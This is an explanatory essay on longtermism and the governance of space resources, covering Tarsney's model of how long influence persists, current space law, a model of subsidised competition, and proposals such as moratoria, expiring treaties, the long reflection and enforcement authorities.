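In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney considers two reasons people might be unable to improve the distant future: they might lack the power, or they might have the power but lack the knowledge to use it well. Tarsney finds the second much more plausible, because an ordinary person who knew the exact probability of every result of every possible action could write a book of instructions for world leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it.

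Tarsney reports that experts often predict politics and economics poorly, and that their accuracy falls the further ahead they look, approaching chance after about five years. There are no large collections of forecasts made more than a century ahead, so nobody can test how well people predict on the timescales that matter for lock-in.

Tarsney explains that to make a lasting improvement, people have to find a good change that they can bring about. The change must then persist, and the situation it replaces must be one that would have persisted without it. This last condition is easy to overlook. Historians question it when they ask whether Britain would have abolished slavery without the Quakers.

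### Tarsney's model

Tarsney uses a simple model to test whether effects wash out too quickly to matter. Suppose someone improves the chance that the world starts the distant future in a good state. Each year there is then a small chance, *r*, of an event that cancels the difference. The good state might end, or it might have come about anyway. The probability that the difference survives for *t* years is

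e^(−*rt*).

If *r* is one in 1,000 a year, the difference has a 37 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years and a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving for 10,000.

Meanwhile civilisation spreads through space in all directions at a constant speed. The volume it has settled grows as the cube of the time, so twice as much time gives eight times as much territory. If value is proportional to territory, the total expected value of the improvement is proportional to

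∫ *t*³ e^(−*rt*) d*t* = 6/*r*⁴,

where the integral runs from the start of settlement to the indefinite future. The exponential always wins in the end, so the total is finite. But because *r* enters to the fourth power, making it ten times smaller makes the total 10,000 times larger.

Tarsney's full model compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Work to prevent human extinction would raise the chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion, a deliberately pessimistic figure. In the model, if humanity survives, settlers leave the Earth in about a thousand years and travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people.

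| Chance per year that something cancels the effect | Value compared with health programmes | Time by which 99% of the value has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 times | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 times | 100,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 times | 1 million years |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million times | 5.6 million years |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.5 billion times | 83 million years |

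The two options are equally good when *r* is about one in 7,400. The first two steps down the table each multiply the value by roughly 10,000, as the formula predicts. The next two multiply it by about 1,400 and then about 30, because by then the settlers have filled the Milky Way and stars are much rarer outside it.

If humanity never leaves the Earth, the result depends much less steeply on *r*. A tenfold fall in *r* then makes the total about ten times larger, until the Earth's limited habitable lifetime starts to matter. In this case, preventing extinction is the better option only if *r* is below about one in 83 million, which is very demanding. But if spending $1 million had a one in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction, and the solar system eventually supported 100 times as much value as it does today, an *r* of one in 170 would be low enough.

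Tarsney designed the example for extinction, but the same method applies to attempts to improve institutions or values. For North and South, *r* would be the yearly chance that it stops mattering which of them won. Tarsney thinks *r* is probably below one in 100 for human survival, but can't rule out that it is small enough to be negligible for 100 trillion years.

History could supply a rough value of *r* for other kinds of influence. If a fifth of some early influence remains after 500 years, as the evidence on national incomes suggests, *r* is about one in 310, which is more than 20 times too high to break even in Tarsney's example. People who expect lock-in would reject this figure. The model can't settle the argument about lock-in, because it needs a value for *r* and the two sides disagree about whether *r* is small.

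One way to handle the disagreement is to average over the possibilities. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that *r* is one in 1,000, but gives a 1 per cent chance to lock-in, with *r* at one in 100,000. By the simple formula, the second case is worth 100 million times as much as the first. Weighted at 1 per cent, it still makes the average about a million times higher than if *r* were certainly one in 1,000, so almost all the expected value comes from a possibility the person thinks is very unlikely.

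Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the distant future is robust for anyone willing to maximise expected value. But on some reasonable views, the case depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Many people think it would be fanatical to base decisions on such small chances. Others reply that ignoring small chances has absurd results too, since one person's vote or seat belt is also unlikely to make a difference. Those chances are easier to estimate, though, because there have been many elections and car crashes.

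Someone who doesn't want to rely on tiny probabilities could plan for a shorter period. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that institutions can plausibly improve life over the next few thousand years, because institutions that work tend to persist and to constrain later decisions. They think claims about effects over millions or billions of years require more contested assumptions, for example that the risk of extinction will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If that risk stayed at one in 1,000 a year, civilisation would last about 1,000 years on average, and no constitution could benefit people for much longer than that.

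Schmidt and Barrett suggest that people who can't foresee what distant generations will need should try to build institutions that are good at improving themselves, for instance by experimenting and learning from the results. This needs much less foresight than choosing the right values for a galaxy, but the institutions would still have to survive the arrival of AGI.

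## Rules that would decide or postpone the first claims

The main existing institution governing space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which had 113 parties in 2023, including every major spacefaring country. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill points out that the treaty repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if the rest of the solar system were secondary.

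### Space law in 2026

Under Article I of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, every country may explore and use space, and should do so for the benefit of all. Article II bans "national appropriation" of space and everything in it through use, occupation, a claim of sovereignty or any other means. Governments must supervise what their companies do there and are liable for damage. But Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) points out that the treaty created no court or police force, and that a country can leave on a year's notice.

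The ban doesn't clearly cover extracted material. A 2015 US law lets American citizens and companies own, use and sell whatever they extract from asteroids, the Moon and other bodies. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws, which Russia has criticised. Supporters compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch although nobody owns the ocean.

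The Artemis Accords, American-led principles for exploring the Moon and beyond, take the same view of mining. They also provide for safety zones, areas around a base or mine where other people's activities could cause harmful interference. The Accords aren't binding, but they are spreading. Shaw (2026), in *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, counts 77 signatories. Open Lunar Foundation's *The Moon* warns that whoever arrives first could set the rules for everyone else, and urges countries to agree on rules before anyone marks out the first perimeter.

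American policy became more assertive in November 2026. *How do we settle the final frontier?* (Salter, 2026) describes a White House proclamation that declares the solar system open to development and permanent presence by American citizens. A proclamation can't amend a treaty, but it shows companies what their government is likely to tolerate.

A UN working group is drafting principles on space resources. In April 2026, its chair told the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* that the group hoped for consensus by 2027. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) quotes a proposed clause, not yet agreed, that says extracting resources would not in itself count as national appropriation. Even full agreement might change little, because a passage in the committee's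 draft preamble, still in brackets, says the principles would create no legally binding rights or obligations.

### What the law leaves open for a Dyson swarm

Suppose an American company starts a Dyson swarm by mining Mercury. It can't claim the planet, but under the 2015 law it owns the rock it removes. No rule limits how much it can remove, so it could take the whole planet apart.

The law on sunlight is even less clear. NASA's Parker Solar Probe already runs on sunlight close to the Sun, and nobody objects. The treaty does not define when collecting sunlight stops being use, which Article I allows, and becomes appropriation, which Article II forbids. A rival whose panels were shaded might not get compensation, because the 1972 convention on liability covers injury and damage to property, and shading a panel does not damage it.

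Safety zones could let a small swarm of solar collectors exclude everyone else. Suppose each collector covers one square kilometre and has a safety zone 100 kilometres in radius. About 1.3 trillion such zones would cover a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, although the collectors would catch only about 0.003 per cent of the Sun's light. The Accords ask signatories to coordinate with each other rather than stay out of the zones, but a powerful owner might treat its zones as borders.

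Salter argues that private settlements may be easier to square with international law than public ones, because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty mentions only national appropriation. But a government that recognises and defends a company's exclusive control might itself be appropriating territory "by any other means". MacAskill thinks it is unclear which private uses would break the treaty. The space lawyer Michelle Hanlon thinks the treaty is too vague to settle disputes over lunar territory, according to The Harvard Crimson's report on her talk, *Space Law Expert Calls 1967 Treaty Too Vague for Modern Moon Race* (2026).

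Clearer law could matter even if no court could enforce it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that other countries would be more likely to stop a seizure of resources, while they still could, if it plainly violated international law. Rainer Zitelmann argues instead, in Reason's *Why you can't settle Mars or colonize the Moon without real property* (2026), that nobody can settle other worlds without real property rights. A limit on how much anyone may take could partly meet both concerns. MacAskill gives the example of a rule that no single country or company may harness most of the Sun's output, or claim most of the accessible stars, this century. A mining company could still have secure title to its mine under that rule.

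### Preparing for a fight to get a better treaty

Governments pay companies to develop space technology, including some that the companies could use against competitors, even though the governments would be liable for the damage. Davies, Francois and Polanco (2026) suggest in *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce* that governments do this because stronger companies win their country better terms when governments eventually divide up space resources.

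Their model has two governments with one company each. Each government announces how much of the cost of "gunships" it will pay, where gunships stand for anything that helps a company seize resources or block a rival. The governments then negotiate a treaty that bans gunships and divides the resources. If the talks fail, the companies fight, and a company with *g* gunships against *g*\* wins with probability

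*g* / (*g* + *g*\*).

Suppose the cost of a fleet rises with the square of its size, and a fleet of the same size costs South four times as much as North. If they bargain equally well, each government promises to pay half the cost. North would then build twice as many gunships as South and win two-thirds of the time.

| | North's expected share | South's expected share | Spent on gunships |
|---|---|---|---|
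| If they fight | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| If they sign a treaty | 67% | 33% | 0 |

The treaty saves North and South what they would have spent on gunships, and they split the saving equally. North still gets twice as much as South, because it would have done better in a fight. Neither government wants to be the only one without a subsidy, because its share would fall. North's share under the treaty would be 69 per cent if only North paid half its company's costs, and 65 per cent if only South did. If both or neither did, it would be 67 per cent.

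Davies and colleagues conclude that a country with cheaper gunships and no disadvantage in bargaining will get more than half the resources. They expect today's leaders in space, mainly the United States, China and Russia, to dictate how the resources are divided. Their historical parallel is the East India Company, which once had more than 260,000 soldiers. European governments also licensed private warships to rob foreign merchants, until they banned the practice in 1856.

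The model shows that governments have this incentive, but not that it is why they spend the money. SpaceX has received more than $15 billion in government contracts since 2015, and governments have more obvious reasons to want rockets. The model also assumes that everyone signs before building any gunships. A country that expected to outgrow the rest of the world might prefer to wait, and by the time it was ready to sign, South might get less than a third.

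### Four ways to divide the stars

MacAskill thinks the default is "seizers keepers", under which whoever grabs space resources holds on to them indefinitely. To compare this with other rules, imagine three countries that want the same 100 star systems:

- The rich country has 60 per cent of the wealth and 10 per cent of the people, and could reach 20 systems first.
- The populous country has 25 per cent of the wealth and 80 per cent of the people, and could reach 10 systems first.
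- The advanced country has the best spacecraft. It has only 15 per cent of the wealth and 10 per cent of the people, but could reach 70 systems first.

In the auction, each country spends the same fraction of its wealth. The trust gives a fifth of the systems to people alive now, in equal shares, and keeps the rest for later generations.

| Rule | Rich | Populous | Advanced | What might become permanent |
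|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possession | 20 | 10 | 70 | The technical lead on launch day |
| Auction | 60 | 25 | 15 | The distribution of wealth on the day of the sale |
| Equal shares | 10 | 80 | 10 | The decision about who counted as a person |
| Trust | 2 | 16 | 2 (80 in trust) | The trustees' power |

The auction's effect also depends on who gets the money. If each country spends a tenth of its wealth and the organisers divide the proceeds equally among everyone, the populous country pays a quarter of the total and receives four-fifths. Its people would be richer immediately, but they would have sold most of their claim to the stars for a small part of Earth's wealth.

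Equal shares might not stay equal, since someone who needs a house may sell a claim to a star they will never see. A ban on sales would prevent this, but would also prevent useful trades between people who want different things.

The trust postpones the hardest question, which is who counts as a later person. If trustees eventually divide the systems by population, and the advanced country doubles its population every year by copying digital people, it will outnumber the other two countries combined within four years. Trustees could instead fix each country's share today, but the trust would then be little more than a delayed version of equal shares.

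If each country has one vote and votes for its own advantage, the auction beats first possession, because the rich country and the populous country both prefer it. The auction also beats equal shares, because the rich country and the advanced country prefer it. But if each person has one vote, the populous country can impose equal shares by itself. The choice of voting rule could therefore matter as much as the rule for dividing the stars.

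Every rule except first possession works only if the advanced country consents to it or other countries can stop that country from breaking it. The advanced country gets 70 systems if it ignores those rules, but at most 15 if it follows one of them. An agreement is therefore easier to reach before anyone knows who will be ahead. MacAskill argues that superintelligence would create such abundance that a country should much prefer a guaranteed 80 per cent of it to an 80 per cent chance of having it all. The same reasoning applies to the stars. It should persuade a government that wants its citizens to live well, but not a government that wants to rule over others.

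These rules also leave open several questions that MacAskill raises: how many star systems should remain as nature reserves, which resources people should govern collectively, and whether owners may create beings that suffer terribly.

### Delaying the first launch

MacAskill expects a gap of perhaps only a few years between people realising that space settlement is near and its beginning. Since nobody has good answers to these questions yet, one option is to postpone the claims. *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that some researchers are already calling for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon for environmental reasons.

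Ord has suggested that new space laws and treaties include a clause making travel beyond the solar system, and claims to anything there, conditional on international agreement. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, because few governments take the possibility of such travel seriously. The physical losses from waiting a century or two would be tiny.

National regulators could enforce such a clause by refusing launch licences, but if a government broke the rule itself, another country would have to act. That country might have little time, because a complete Dyson swarm would need only about six hours to collect the energy for Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-braked probes to every galaxy in range. Inspectors would therefore have to limit the swarm long before anyone planned a launch. A single small probe is even harder to police. By their figures, launching a 5-kilogram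 antimatter probe takes about as much energy as humanity now uses in three days, not counting the energy needed to make its fuel. Once it had left, the other parties could only launch their own or try to overtake it.

Governments might accept a restriction more readily if it applied only in future circumstances. MacAskill suggests one that starts when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the Earth's. If the space economy then doubled every seven and a half months, as in the fastest plans for Mercury, it would equal the Earth's present economy about four years later. If it doubled every month, this would take less than seven months.

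### Claims and laws that expire

MacAskill also proposes that major new laws and institutions end after a set time unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson made a similar argument in a letter to James Madison, saying that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Since AI might bring centuries of change within 20 years, a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

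Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements came into force four years after that. MacAskill reports that starting with temporary agreements helped bring in countries other than the United States.

The approach has problems, some of which MacAskill acknowledges. Countries might waste enormous resources competing for influence before each renewal. The result also depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If first possession applies once the treaty expires, the country with the fastest spacecraft has a strong incentive to block renewal. If the treaty instead continues until everyone agrees to replace it, any country that benefits from it can make it permanent by refusing to replace it.

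Time-limited claims to distant stars would be even harder to enforce. A government can evict a tenant from an orbit near the Earth, but a settler 1,000 light years away wouldn't hear that a 20-year lease had ended until at least 1,000 years later. If territory is easy to defend, the settler could refuse to leave.

### The long reflection

The long reflection, as Ord describes it in *The Precipice*, is more ambitious. Humanity would reduce the risk of destroying itself to a low level and keep it there, then take as long as it needed to think before spreading to the stars. Meanwhile, ordinary life, science and politics would carry on.

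The proposal leaves open who would decide when the reflection was over. Requiring everyone to agree would let one stubborn group prolong it for ever, while requiring only a majority would let that majority make its values permanent. Stone puts the chance that civilisation will work through all the hard moral questions at only 10 to 30 per cent, and expects success to come mostly from superintelligent AI that does the thinking quickly.

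People who are already certain of their answer have the most reason to leave early, so the first defectors are likely to be the least reflective. Even a small risk of defection would add up across many groups and years. If 1,000 groups could each launch a probe, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year, the chance of no launches in a century would be about one in 22,000. A long reflection therefore requires either that very few groups can launch or that someone can stop them.

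### Measures against one-party control

MacAskill also proposes ways to prevent any one party from becoming dominant before the claims begin. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, require it to obey the law, and have more than one branch of government oversee it. Several countries could build AGI together. American allies could build more of the most advanced chip factories, so that every country would need the others.

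Courts and legislatures would enforce the domestic measures, so those measures would fail if a coup succeeded. A country that broke its promises to other countries would lose access to chips, trade or cooperation, though it could stockpile chips first. MacAskill warns that some of these measures could worsen an arms race.

MacAskill is somewhat hopeful that rivals could agree to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but if the game is repeated, the threat of retaliation can keep both honest. Spying would make cheating hard to hide for long. Whether this is enough depends on how fast the cheater grows. If others take three months to respond, a cheater whose industry doubles every seven and a half months gains a lead of only about 30 per cent, and they can probably still punish it, but one whose industry doubles every month will be eight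 times their size.

### An authority strong enough to say no

All these plans eventually need someone who can stop a determined defector. That authority might become the permanent ruler that people wanted to prevent. Hanson raised this objection to MacAskill's version of the long reflection.

Stone has sketched an enforcer for a settled galaxy, which would be stronger than any other owner because nobody else could hold more than a fixed amount of territory. Stone guesses that attacking a star system takes about five times the resources of defending it. If the limit were 1 per cent of all resources and ten owners rebelled together, the enforcer would need half of everything to defeat their 10 per cent. Stone thinks the ratio could be as high as 20 to one, and the enforcer would then need 80 per cent to defeat just four rebels. So if defence is much easier than attack, an authority strong enough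 to overturn old claims is also strong enough to rule everyone.

The authority would need far less power if it acted before anyone had established settlements. A few inspectors and the ability to disable a launcher might be enough in the solar system, where attack is easier. This is the best argument for agreeing on rules early. But the authority could also launch its own probes while stopping everyone else from launching theirs.

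Stone considers two weaker arrangements. Owners could promise to unite against anyone who exceeded the limit, but among billions of independent civilisations, a few would eventually combine their resources. Or an unarmed monitoring system could look for forbidden projects and raise the alarm. It would be much less dangerous than an armed enforcer, but somebody would still have to respond.

A temporary mandate is another possible safeguard. Suppose five blocs review an authority every 20 years, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wanting to end it. If any one bloc can end the mandate, the authority has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving ten reviews, or 200 years. If three must agree, it has a 92 per cent chance. A small change in the voting rule can therefore greatly change how long the authority is likely to last. This example leaves out that real blocs would influence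 one another, and that the authority might threaten or bribe them.

AI could make a weak authority more reliable by enforcing only what the treaty specifies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes hypothetical AI "treaty bots" that both sides can verify. But it warns that such an agreement could last indefinitely even if both sides came to regret it, so the treaty would have to specify when the bots stop enforcing it.

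### Some things might be worth fixing

Some people who fear lock-in still want certain options closed permanently. A permanent ban on slavery or torture would rule out many possible futures, but few people would want those futures. There is a similar case for permanently banning weapons that could destroy a galaxy, since one use would end everyone's chance to reconsider.

Some constitutions already protect certain rules from amendment. Germany's forbids any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity. But the American constitution protected a great wrong until 1808, by barring any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Its drafters would probably have fixed the wrong list of basic rights permanently if they could have. People writing such a list today might leave out digital minds, which MacAskill expects to make up almost all future beings.

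One remedy is to let later generations add to the list of protected beings and forbidden acts but never shorten it. They could then protect beings the original list left out, but they couldn't lift a mistaken ban. For instance, a rule against creating minds that can suffer might also prevent trillions of good lives.

### Leaving it to rival settlers

The opposite view is that many independent settlers are safer than any authority, because no single mistake about values would spoil the whole future. If one society becomes a tyranny, the others survive, the tyranny's subjects may be able to escape, and everyone can see that people live better elsewhere.

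Suppose any society has a 10 per cent chance of becoming terrible. Under a single authority, there is a 10 per cent chance that every society is terrible and a 90 per cent chance that none is. With 100 independent societies, an average of ten will be terrible, and the chance that none is terrible is less than one in 30,000. The expected share is 10 per cent either way. Someone whose main fear is total disaster should prefer independence, while someone who thinks even one world of torture is intolerable has a reason to prefer the authority. Stone takes the second position, and also fears that independent settlers would eventually set off a catastrophe that destroyed their neighbours.

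The two options may not be equally risky. Power might corrupt a single authority and raise its 10 per cent, and fierce competition might do the same to the settlers. Independence also protects people only if it already exists. If one country has already taken most of the Sun's energy and can stop others from launching, leaving space unregulated will give that country control of the stars.
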